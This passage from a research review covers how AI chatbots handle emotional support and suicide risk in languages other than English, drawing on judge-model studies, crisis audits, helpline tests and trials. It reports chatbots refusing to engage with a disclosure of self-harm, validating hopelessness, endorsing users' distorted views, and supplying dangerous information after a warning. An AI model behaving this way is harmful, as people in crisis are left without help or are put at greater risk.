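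Badawi and colleagues averaged the scores over all 1,000 messages before they calculated consistency, so a judge with high consistency can rank models but may still score single replies unreliably. The judges' empathy scores for single replies were typically off by about 1.1 points, more than the difference between the best and worst models.

Safety had the lowest consistency, partly because the replies differed little in how safe they were. The experts gave every model an average safety score of at least 4.46 out of 5, so the test had few unsafe replies for a judge to catch. The results therefore don't show whether a judge would notice a dangerous reply, which it must do when researchers use it to test responses to suicide risk.

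If a judge always overrates empathy by the same amount, researchers can subtract that amount. But SPLIT's jury made much larger errors in Ukrainian than in English on two of the three scales, so a correction based on English ratings would leave most of the Ukrainian error on those scales. Researchers need human ratings in each language to correct a judge's scores in that language.

### Bengali replies and psychologists' answers

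Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, collected 625 accounts of personal problems in Bangladesh from Facebook groups, a television advice programme and student questionnaires. Psychologists answered 188 of them in Bengali, and three models answered the rest. The researchers compared a plain prompt with a guided one, which included examples of the psychologists' answers and told the model to consider the person's feelings and circumstances before replying. Grok 4 was the judge:

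| Writer | Empathy | Cultural fit | Clarity | Ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, plain | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, guided | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, plain | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, guided | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, guided | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Psychologists | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

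With a plain prompt, the models wrote clear Bengali, but their replies had poor cultural fit. The guided prompt closed about half of the gap in cultural fit between the models and the psychologists. The size of the psychologists' lead is uncertain because the two groups answered different cases. The researchers also replaced dialect, emojis and Bengali typed in Latin letters with standard Bengali, so the messages were easier to answer than those a real service would receive.

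Psychologists also scored the models' replies without seeing Grok's scores. Their agreement with Grok was 0.71 overall, which is far better than in SPLIT. It was 0.75 for loneliness but only 0.59 for sexual abuse and 0.57 for self-destructive thoughts, although the last figure comes from 28 replies. Grok was least reliable on the cases where a bad reply could do the most harm. A service could let a judge model screen replies about loneliness and have psychologists read all replies about abuse or self-harm.

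### Korean replies and native speakers

In *Multilingual, Not Multicultural*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2025) rewrote English conversations about emotions to fit Korean life instead of only translating them. To explain why, they gave the example of asking someone on their birthday whether they had seaweed soup that morning, which in Korean is a warm remark that invokes a shared tradition. Four native speakers then scored the replies of five models. For cultural appropriateness, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.04, Qwen2 2.14, Llama 3.1 2.94, the Korean-trained EXAONE 3.71 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.64.

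EXAONE is about the same size as the three weaker models, so Lee and colleagues credit its Korean training text. This explanation is plausible but rests on one model, and Claude did even better without being a Korean specialist. In *Too Polite to be Human*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) found that neither larger size nor extra training in Korean consistently improved empathy. Both results may hold, because EXAONE learned from a large amount of Korean text from the start, and adding Korean examples later may have less effect.

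In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o rated the models' replies lower in Korean than in English. Native speakers scored only the Korean replies, so the comparison between languages depends on GPT-4o's ratings. These correlated with the native speakers' scores at 0.65 in Korean, but nobody checked whether GPT-4o was equally strict in both languages.

### Arabic replies and disagreement between raters

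In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected Arabic replies from six models to 1,623 prompts on subjects such as religion, family, gender and health. Three native Arabic speakers, usually from different regions, scored each reply for cultural appropriateness. The raters spent about 2,000 hours on the 29,214 scores and gave a written reason for each.

Google's Gemini 3.1 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic, had nearly equal average ratings (3.84 and 3.83), but raters marked them down for different reasons. A secular or Western framing accounted for 28% of the reasons given for Gemini's low scores and 6% of those for Fanar's. Errors of fact or scripture accounted for 6% of the reasons for Gemini and 29% for Fanar. An instruction to answer from Arabic cultural norms would probably help Gemini, but it would not correct Fanar's misquoted verses.

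The raters often disagreed with each other too. Their scores were within one point in 74% of comparisons, and their overall agreement was 0.58. On the most contested prompts, some gave a 1 and others a 5, and both sides gave coherent reasons. If SPLIT's single rater was about as consistent as these raters, even a perfect judge would have reached a correlation of only about 0.76. Human inconsistency alone doesn't explain why the jury's correlations were as low as they were, between −0.10 and 0.20.

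Altinisik and colleagues also trained a small scoring model on their ratings. Its scores correlated with the raters' at 0.74 for models left out of its training data. This suggests that an automatic judge can work outside English if enough native speakers first supply example ratings, which is difficult in languages with few researchers.

However, a culturally appropriate reply can still be poor support. The raters scored replies by how well they respected widely shared norms. A woman who wants to leave a violent husband may need advice that many people around her would reject, and a reply that persuades her to stay could score 5 on this scale.

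There is much less evidence for African languages. In *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*, Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026) adapted a model for South Africa by adding local greetings, spiritual references and an emphasis on community to cognitive behavioural therapy. Clinical psychologists reviewed its replies, but no prospective users have tried it.

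### Why fluent replies can hide poor support

Current models write grammatical, polite text full of caring phrases. A quick reader or a model judge picks up these features most easily, while it is harder to see whether the reply also suits the person. A developer who cannot read Ukrainian has a further difficulty, because translating the replies into English would smooth out much of the stiff wording that SPLIT's rater objected to.

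Readers without clinical training tend to rate models' replies highly. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people compared replies to someone who had suffered verbal harassment. For emotional validation (acknowledging that a person's feelings make sense), they gave GPT-4o an average of 5.25 and mental health professionals 4.07. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) warns that raters may prefer longer, more comprehensive replies. Length did not affect scores in the Arabic study, perhaps because its raters had to justify each one.

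Validation can also be misplaced. Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *I Understand How You Feel*, asked small models to decide when to offer it in English and Japanese conversations. In both languages, about six in ten of the moments that GPT-4.1 nano chose were wrong according to the study's labels, though native speakers agreed with those labels only 72% of the time. Park and colleagues similarly found that most models expressed empathy more intensely in Korean than Korean speakers did.

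Too much agreement can harm someone who is wrong about their situation, such as a depressed person who is sure that their friends despise them. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found that replies written in the style of a friend endorsed users' interpretations and moral judgements more often than other replies, yet readers rated them about as helpful. A majority vote of non-expert readers caught only 60% of the endorsements that experts had confirmed. Native speakers therefore cannot replace clinicians, although they are better placed than an English-speaking clinician to notice unnatural wording.

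Scoring one reply at a time may also miss problems that build up over a conversation. In *MATE* (2025), 20 Koreans who chatted with a model said its empathy felt hollow, too positive or unconditional, while 9 said it felt right. A standard automatic measure, applied to English translations of each reply, gave the two groups almost the same median empathy scores (0.303 and 0.313). With only 29 people, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, and the translation may have removed some of what bothered the first group.

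## Responses to suicide risk and referral to local help

When a person tells a chatbot that they want to die, the chatbot should reply warmly and fluently, but it also has to assess how much danger they are in and direct them to someone who can help. Empathy ratings reveal little about whether it does either of these. Researchers have audited both skills in tens of thousands of test conversations, but the audits provide little information about languages other than English.

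### What a good reply contains

No universal standard sets out what a chatbot must do when a user may be suicidal. One of the most detailed proposals is the scoring guide of VERA-MH, an open-source test from Spring Health, an American mental health company. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, divide a safe response into five parts:

- The chatbot notices statements that may indicate suicide risk, including vague ones.
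- It asks at least one clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts or safety, because the answer determines how urgent the situation is.
- It guides the person to human help. This means naming a specific crisis service, encouraging them to contact a professional and someone they trust, and talking through whatever stops them from calling. If the danger is immediate, it also encourages them to stay with another person and move away from anything they could use to harm themselves.
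- It is supportive without agreeing that the situation is hopeless.
- It keeps within its limits as an AI. It does not diagnose the person, supply dangerous information or encourage them to rely on it instead of on people.

By this standard, refusing to talk is a bad reply, even though it contains nothing harmful.

Language can affect every part of a chatbot's response to suicide risk. The chatbot may miss an indirect statement about suicide in Korean that it would have caught in English, or ask a direct question about suicide so awkwardly that the person does not recognise it as one. Referral also depends on where the person is, because most helplines serve only one country.

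### Harmful replies to single messages

The simplest audits score a model's reply to a single message. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) sent each of 2,046 English messages from 12 public collections to five models three times. A model judge scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 2.79% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast.

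These rates are low partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. On messages about self-harm, the share of harmful replies was 1.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 2.9% for GPT-4o-mini, 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout and 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast. Many of the worst replies opened with a brief warning and then supplied the dangerous information. The models were most likely to do this when someone asked a factual question without saying why.

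Counting only harmful replies also misses a milder fault. GPT-4o-mini often answered suicidal messages with a stock apology that it could not help, followed by general advice to see a professional. About 27% of its replies to these messages scored in the middle of the scale. GPT-5-nano, released a year later, more often named specific services and suggested what to do next. The study shows a clear improvement between these two small OpenAI models, but only in English.

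### Conversations with simulated users

People often reveal suicidal thoughts gradually, so newer audits use whole conversations in which one model plays the user and another scores the chatbot. VERA-MH has 100 fictional users, 90 of them at some risk of suicide and 10 at none. Each has two conversations with the chatbot, and a model judge answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions about each conversation. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one chatbot at about $220.

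*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version of the test against clinicians' ratings. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with three rating each conversation. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and the model judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. All six worked for Spring Health, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

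The clinicians found that the chatbot had failed to notice a possible risk in only 1.5% of ratings. In 53%, the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In 15%, it gave no specific, valid crisis service that was open around the clock.

The 1.5% figure is probably too optimistic for people who only hint at suicide. The developers designed some simulated users to be open about their thoughts and others to be guarded, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched the design only 36.5% of the time. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases in a test by the company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays. Subtle hints are also the hardest part of a message to convey in another language, so gaps between languages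 may be larger for hints than for explicit statements.

Risk can also build up over a conversation. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. They ran each simulated user three times with each of nine chatbots, giving 810 conversations. The chatbots' concerning behaviour tended to increase with each exchange, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis.

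In one pattern they describe, a depressed user expresses hopelessness and the chatbot treats it as understandable. The user feels understood but withdraws further, and the chatbot then validates the withdrawal too. Each reply could pass an audit that checks replies one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average risk and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were significantly safer than older ones, except for Grok.

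The largest of these audits comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reported the results in August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It used anonymised patterns from real chats, provided by OpenAI and Anthropic, to make the simulated users more realistic.

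Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Replies increasingly combined a suggestion to seek support with the harmful material the user had asked for. An audit that checks only for a helpline would pass these replies.

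### Missing steps after recognition

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do once they have recognised a crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations. For each conversation, they also revised a model-drafted checklist of what the reply should contain, in which the most important items carried more weight. Of the 25 models tested, the best met 88.4% of the weighted items and the median model met 71.4%.

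The median model did well at avoiding harmful content (94.5%) and moralising (98.2%), but it met only 70.3% of the items on practical resources and 46.0% of those on calming the situation. A developer who tested only for harmful content would miss almost all of this shortfall.

In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians had specified for getting help. DistressBench is probably the research behind *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an October 2026 TIME article which reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources.

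Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing step. Of these, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route at any point, which implies that about 2% of all conversations with a recognised crisis, rather than a third, ended without one. The more common problem was incomplete or generic guidance, such as a helpline number for someone who needed a more specific service or safety step.

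Other tests have found worse results, mostly with older or smaller products. In a 2025 study described in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, general-purpose chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to appropriate resources in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse. Scienceline (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. None responded adequately, 15 were marginal and 14 were inadequate. A chatbot marketed for mental health therefore does not necessarily handle a crisis better than ChatGPT does.

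### Results by language

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Belli, Rein and their colleagues all state that they tested only in English. Weilnhammer and colleagues varied the user profile and chatbot across 810 conversations but did not compare languages, and Axios reported no results by language for Transluce. The progress these audits show may not extend to Hindi or Swahili, because safety training in English may not carry over to other languages.

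Automatically translating an English test would be a poor way to find out. Belli and colleagues warn against it because indirect references to suicide differ between languages and automatic translation often loses them. Their fictional users also mainly reflect the population and values of the United States. A Tamil version would need new users with different families, worries and ways of mentioning death, as well as clinicians who can judge the replies in Tamil. A test run costs $220, which is little compared with the cost of that work.

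Developers test their own models before release and publish some of the results in reports called system cards. Anthropic's system cards give safety results in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. These languages span several scripts and language families, but the cards omit Spanish and Portuguese, two of the three most common languages on ChatGPT after English. They also omit Bengali, Ukrainian and Swahili.

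A safety score for a language shows how well a model handles suicide risk only if the score is broken down by topic. Suppose that 5% of the Hindi test messages concern suicide and self-harm, and the rest concern weapons, fraud and other dangers. A model that handled all the other messages well but failed on half of those about suicide and self-harm would still score 97.5% in Hindi. A suicide and self-harm score that combines all seven languages can also hide failures in one of them. If each language contributed equally, a miss rate of 30% in Hindi and 2% in each of the other six would average 6%. Users and regulators need a separate suicide and self-harm score for each language.

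A model can decline every dangerous request in Korean and still fail to ask a suicidal user whether they are safe, so testing refusals alone is not enough to assess how it responds to suicide risk. To match the current English audits, developers would have to report, for each language, how often the model recognises a crisis, asks about it and offers suitable help.

### Detection, banners and helpline directories

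A chatbot's model may mention a crisis service in its reply, or the product may show one in a banner next to the conversation. For the banner, a classifier scans the conversation for signs of risk. Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers "designed to recognize signs of crisis and surface support in real time." When the classifier detects a risk, the product estimates the user's country and looks up services there to display. The helpline numbers may come from an outside directory such as ThroughLine's, which covers more than 170 countries.

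This arrangement clearly helps in languages that the model handles badly, because a banner can show the right number even if the model's reply in Amharic, for example, is confused. But the classifier also has to work in Amharic, and it may have been trained mostly on English. If the model and the classifier both miss the same indirect message, the user sees neither a suitable reply nor a banner.

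A filter can also react to the wrong signal. One of the models that Rein and colleagues tested returned no text in 7.5% of conversations overall. The rate was 34.2% in conversations that followed a pattern of escalation, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. The filter was responding more to agitation than to danger. If people express agitation differently in different languages, a filter like this could block replies far more often in one language than in another.

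Most audits do not cover banners. VERA-MH scores only the text of the reply and ignores pop-ups and any handover to human staff, so it is a fair test of the model but does not test the whole product. A chatbot with weak replies and a reliable banner may serve people better than its score suggests, and a company that rents the same model without the banner may serve them worse.

### Helplines for the wrong country

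Even a chatbot that understands every word of a message may not know where its writer is. Someone who writes in Spanish may be in Texas, Madrid or Lima, and each needs a different number. English has the same problem, as the reporter Robert Hart showed in London in December 2025. For a test published in The Verge, Hart, in *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, told a range of chatbots that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and asked for the number of a crisis line:

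| Chatbot | First response |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini | Correct services for the UK |
| Claude, Character.AI, DeepSeek | US crisis lines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a question about location |
| Grok | Declined to engage, but pointed to an international suicide prevention association |
| Meta AI | Declined to respond, then gave services in Florida once Hart left out the mention of self-harm |
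| Replika | Ignored the disclosure, then gave UK services when Hart repeated the request |
| Earkick, Therachat | US numbers only |
| Ash | The US 988 line |

Hart's message was explicit and in plain English, so most of these failures had little to do with understanding it. Claude and Meta AI could both identify his location when he asked, but had not used it to choose a helpline, so their failures were not due to missing information either. Earkick, Therachat and Ash, all designed for mental health support, did no better than the general-purpose chatbots.

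This was one reporter's test with one message, and some of the products have changed since. Meta called its result a glitch and fixed it. When Hart tried Ash again, its reply still gave the American number, but a pop-up now showed the correct services for the UK. A person in crisis would have had to work out which to trust.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They ran their tests outside the United States, but the models commonly gave generic or American contact details. They sent each message on its own, without information about the user, so the models seem to treat an English message of unknown origin as American. A product that passes the user's country to the model could avoid many of these errors.

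Automatic estimates of a user's country are not completely reliable. When Hart used a VPN, a service that makes a device appear to be in another country, ChatGPT and Gemini gave helpline numbers for the country he had selected. This is reasonable, but some people need a VPN to reach a chatbot from home, and they would get numbers for the wrong country. The experts Hart interviewed recommended that a chatbot without reliable location information ask where the user is before giving a number. Giving a wrong number first and asking afterwards is worse, because someone in acute distress may give up after one failed call.

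The number also has to be current. In a study led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND, ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated American hotline number instead of 988, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. This happened in the country and language that developers test most. A model that relies on its training text can repeat any number that was common there, whereas a directory can replace an old number the same day. If a small country's helplines rarely appear online, the training text may not contain a correct number at all. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, which appears to describe the test of 29 chatbots, also names incorrect emergency numbers as the biggest problem.

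In the six-language comparison mentioned earlier, Claude named a specific crisis line only in German. This may be because a model that guesses the user's country from the language has fewer countries to choose from in German than in Spanish, French or English, which are each spoken across several continents. That would not explain why Claude named no line in Italian, which is spoken mostly in one country.

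### Whether anyone answers in the user's language

An up-to-date helpline number for the right country can still connect callers to someone who does not understand them. A Ukrainian refugee in Warsaw who describes her distress to a chatbot in Ukrainian may receive the number of a Polish helpline. This referral would probably count as correct in the audits above, because the service exists and is in the right country. None of those audits reports whether the recommended services could answer in the user's language. Hart's test could not have revealed this problem, since an English speaker in London can use almost any British helpline.

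Translating the banner may make matters worse. If the refugee reads "Call now to talk to someone" in Ukrainian, she will reasonably expect a Ukrainian speaker to answer. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Hart that culturally or geographically inappropriate resources could leave a person "even more dejected and hopeless." A call that ends because neither person understands the other could have the same effect.

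Small losses at each step can add up to a large gap. Suppose a product detects 95% of English speakers at risk and 80% of Ukrainian speakers at risk, and identifies the right country for 90% of both groups. Suppose also that every helpline it lists for English speakers can answer in English, but only 40% of those it lists for Ukrainian speakers can answer in Ukrainian. About 86% of the English speakers at risk would then get a usable number, compared with 29% of the Ukrainian speakers. Even perfect detection would raise the Ukrainian figure only to 36%, so most of the gap in this example comes from the shortage of helplines that answer in Ukrainian.

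Developers can make better use of existing services by keeping a directory of the languages each helpline answers in, its hours, and whether it offers text chat, which is easier to translate than a phone call. For a Ukrainian speaker in Poland, the chatbot could list a Ukrainian-language service first and state when a helpline answers only in Polish. If no suitable service is open, it could write a short sentence in Polish for the person to read to an emergency operator, and encourage them to contact someone nearby who speaks both languages. Auditors could check the directory by calling the listed services, with their agreement, and asking which languages their staff speak.

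## Trials and real-world use outside English

An audit can show what a chatbot tells someone in crisis, but not whether people feel better after using it for a month. Researchers test that with randomised trials, which assign people by chance to the tool or an alternative. After release, conversation records, surveys and case reports give some idea of what happens to ordinary users. All these kinds of evidence exist outside English, but very little of the evidence concerns current LLMs.

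### What English-language trials have found

The scripted chatbot Woebot provides a benchmark. Students who used it for two weeks improved more on depression than students who received only information, with an effect size of about 0.44, meaning the gap between the groups was about 0.44 times the typical spread of scores. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* similarly found consistent short-term improvements in depression across 14 studies, but mixed results for anxiety.

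The best-known trial of a generative chatbot is the American trial of Therabot. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than a waiting list did. A waiting list is a weak comparison because the people on it know they are getting no help from the study.

Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024) tested Fido, a Polish chatbot, in *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, partly because there was little evidence outside English, especially for highly inflected languages. In Polish, a word's ending changes with its role in the sentence, and past-tense verbs also show the subject's gender. A tool that looks for keywords therefore has to recognise many forms of each word, and a script that addresses a woman as a man will sound careless.

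Researchers in non-English-speaking countries often test in English, so a study's location is a poor guide to the language of the tool. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) worked mostly from a Czech university but recruited 185 English-speaking adults for *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes an evaluation in Germany, also with English-speaking participants.

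### A scripted chatbot in Jordan

The strongest result outside English comes from STARS, a chatbot that the World Health Organization (WHO) designed for distressed young people. *A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents* (Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Jordan with 344 people aged 18 to 21, including Syrian refugees. One group received ten chatbot sessions and five short weekly phone calls from trained helpers who were not mental health specialists. The other received enhanced usual care, which was basic information about stress.

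Three months after treatment, the STARS group had improved more, with effect sizes of 0.70 for anxiety and 0.61 for depression. People with more severe symptoms benefited about as much as the rest. Before this trial, the developers had worked with young people to adapt STARS to the local culture and had run a small feasibility trial, according to Elrha's *Effectiveness of a self-help chatbot for conflict-affected youth*.

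However, *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health* explains that the STARS chatbot, called Salam in Jordan, follows a decision tree, so it is not an LLM. *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention* describes how users pick their answers from a list and all receive essentially the same content. The trial is good evidence that a carefully adapted programme can help young Arabic speakers, but it provides almost no evidence on whether software can interpret distress that someone types in Arabic, because this chatbot did not have to.

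The phone calls may also account for part of the effect. Another WHO programme, Step-by-Step, delivers self-help without a chatbot. *A self-guided digital mental health intervention for Syrian refugees* describes two trials in Lebanon in which helpers contacted participants every week, with small to medium effects. In a trial with Syrian refugees in Egypt, where participants had to ask for help, the effects were smaller and slightly more people dropped out. The trials took place in different countries, so weekly contact may not explain the whole difference, but a company that copied the STARS script without the helpers should expect a weaker result.

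A trial of this size can also miss serious harm. If about 170 people used STARS and none came to harm, the true rate could still be nearly 2%. For a tool with 100,000 users, that would be almost 2,000 people.

### An LLM chatbot in China

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of an AI agent trained on a large language model*, tested an LLM in Chinese. They recruited 865 people aged 18 to 25 through Douyin, a short-video app, and excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental illness. One group chatted with the app's companion bot for 28 days while the other waited. The averages for people who completed the study were:

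| | Start | Two weeks | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (0–27), chatbot | 9.84 | 9.70 | 9.13 |
| Depression (0–27), waiting list | 10.44 | 10.17 | 10.18 |
| Anxiety (0–21), chatbot | 7.63 | 7.43 | 6.86 |
| Anxiety (0–21), waiting list | 7.77 | 7.70 | 7.54 |

Over four weeks, depression scores fell by 0.71 points in the chatbot group and 0.26 in the waiting group. The 0.45-point difference is less than a tenth of the typical spread of scores, and the difference for anxiety is only slightly larger. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the bot effectively relieves mild symptoms, but few users would notice a change this small.

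They also report a significant benefit for depression after two weeks, although by then the average score had fallen more in the waiting group (0.27 points) than in the chatbot group (0.14). Their analysis adjusted for how many days people had chatted and how many words they had written. Because the waiting group had not yet chatted, this adjustment can't be separated from the effect of being in the chatbot group, and the averages are easier to trust.

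A bigger problem is that 37.3% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 11.0% of the waiting group. This is partly because people in the chatbot group could fill in the later questionnaires only if they had chatted on at least about eight days in each fortnight. The final comparison is therefore between fairly committed users and nearly everyone who waited. People who dropped out had been slightly more depressed at the start, so the chatbot may have suited them less. Staff also assigned people to groups in the order they reached them, which is weaker than random assignment.

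More than half of the participants who chatted often enough said the payment had encouraged them to continue. Even fewer would probably have lasted four weeks without it.

### Comparisons with human help

A few trials have compared a chatbot with human help, which is closer to the choice a health service faces. In Hong Kong, *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* assigned 62 people to a local chatbot and 62 to a telephone line staffed by nurses. The chatbot group's average depression score fell from 5.13 to 3.68, and its average anxiety score from 4.74 to 3.40. These people had few symptoms at the start, and some would probably have improved anyway, because people tend to sign up for help when they feel worse than usual. Everyone in the chatbot group completed both questionnaires, but only 41 people in the hotline group did, so comparisons between the groups are unreliable.

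In a much larger Israeli trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* assigned 977 distressed students to an AI tool, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list, and 64.4% completed the assessment three months later. It examines whether students' loneliness, social support and style of attachment to others change how much they benefit. If these factors do, a tool's average effect could differ between two countries even if it worked equally well in both languages.

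Trials also move more slowly than model development. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, published in May 2026, compared human therapists with a chatbot on the Chinese messaging service QQ. The chatbot used the version of GPT-3.5 available in October 2023. The researchers also limited access to scheduled session times, whereas most people can open ChatGPT at any time.

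Another Chinese trial tested Emohaa, which combined a scripted bot with one that used a small Chinese language model. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* notes that human moderators monitored the conversations and reviewed flagged content. The trial therefore does not show that a product without moderators would be safe.

Patients may be harder to engage than volunteers. A Japanese team gave a chatbot called emol to young people on psychiatric waiting lists, but had to end the trial early. *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* discusses how difficult it was to keep these adolescents engaged. Most other trials recruited students or young adults. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression in University Students* (Klos, Escoredo and colleagues, 2021) reports one such trial in Argentina, and *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults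 With Depressive Symptoms* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports another in China. None of these trials took place in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

### Why a trial in one language does not license another

If a company has tested an LLM chatbot in English, its own trial and STARS together would not show that the chatbot works in Arabic. The company's trial tested English replies, and STARS tested a scripted Arabic chatbot combined with weekly phone calls, so neither tested an LLM that writes to people in Arabic.

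Results from an English trial apply more readily to a translated scripted tool than to an LLM used in another language. Clinicians can read the whole Arabic version of a scripted tool and confirm that it contains the same exercises, so the remaining uncertainty is mainly about the users and their circumstances. An LLM, however, generates new replies. It may misinterpret an idiom, rate a message as less serious than the same message in English, or offer a helpline that nobody nearby can use, and none of these faults would have affected the English result.

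The alternatives to a chatbot also differ between places. The STARS trial compared its chatbot with basic information about stress. Specialist care is scarce in the country where the trial took place, according to its protocol, *Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress*. The same chatbot might add little for a student in Berlin who is already seeing a therapist.

Running the same trial in two languages would answer the question directly, but it would require many participants. If the true effect were 0.4 in one language and 0.2 in the other, researchers would need about 1,600 participants per language, more than four times the size of the STARS trial, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two small trials with similar results would therefore be weak evidence that a tool works equally well in both languages.

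### Claude's values in 20 languages

Developers have far more data than any trial. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 conversations with its chatbot, sampled equally across three models and the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai. All involved a subjective task, such as giving feedback or advice, but perhaps few were about mental health.

Claude itself marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed. Anthropic then looked for values that tend to appear together and summarised them as four scales. It adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that the user had expressed, so that a Hindi speaker who asked for comfort would not count as evidence that Claude is warmer in Hindi. The languages nearest each end of the scales were:

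| Scale | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth: Hindi, Arabic | Rigour: English, Russian |
| Deference or caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Depth or brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Candour: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |

Replies in Hindi and Arabic contained more polite language, humour and affirmation of people's ideas, while replies in English and Russian more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a business plan, which may seem stronger or weaker to its author depending on whether they asked for feedback in Hindi or Russian.

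If replies in Arabic lean towards warmth and deference, Arabic speakers may also have distressing false beliefs questioned less often.

Languages differed least on deference versus caution and on depth versus brevity. This is mildly reassuring, because caution includes harm reduction and responsible guidance. But an average over ordinary requests for advice may not reflect the rare conversation about suicide.

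The four scales also capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule it out. Such bias is plausible, since the model judges in Chorna's test were much more lenient in Ukrainian than in English. A labelling model that mistook ordinary Hindi courtesy for warmth would make Claude appear warmer in Hindi.

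Anthropic does not yet know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. Xu and Hu similarly left open whether the shifts they found were bias or adaptation. Anthropic suggests asking users about their wellbeing and trust in Claude, then comparing their answers with the values in Claude's replies. For mental health, that would be more informative than measuring more replies alone.

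### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, looked for missed crises in real conversations with Ash, the purpose-built tool that gave Hart an American number in London. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data.

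A model judge read every conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Where the judge found a possible risk that Ash's own classifier had not flagged, clinical psychologists read the conversation:

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Real risk | 45 | 35 |
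| Real risk and no crisis service offered | 3 | 0 |

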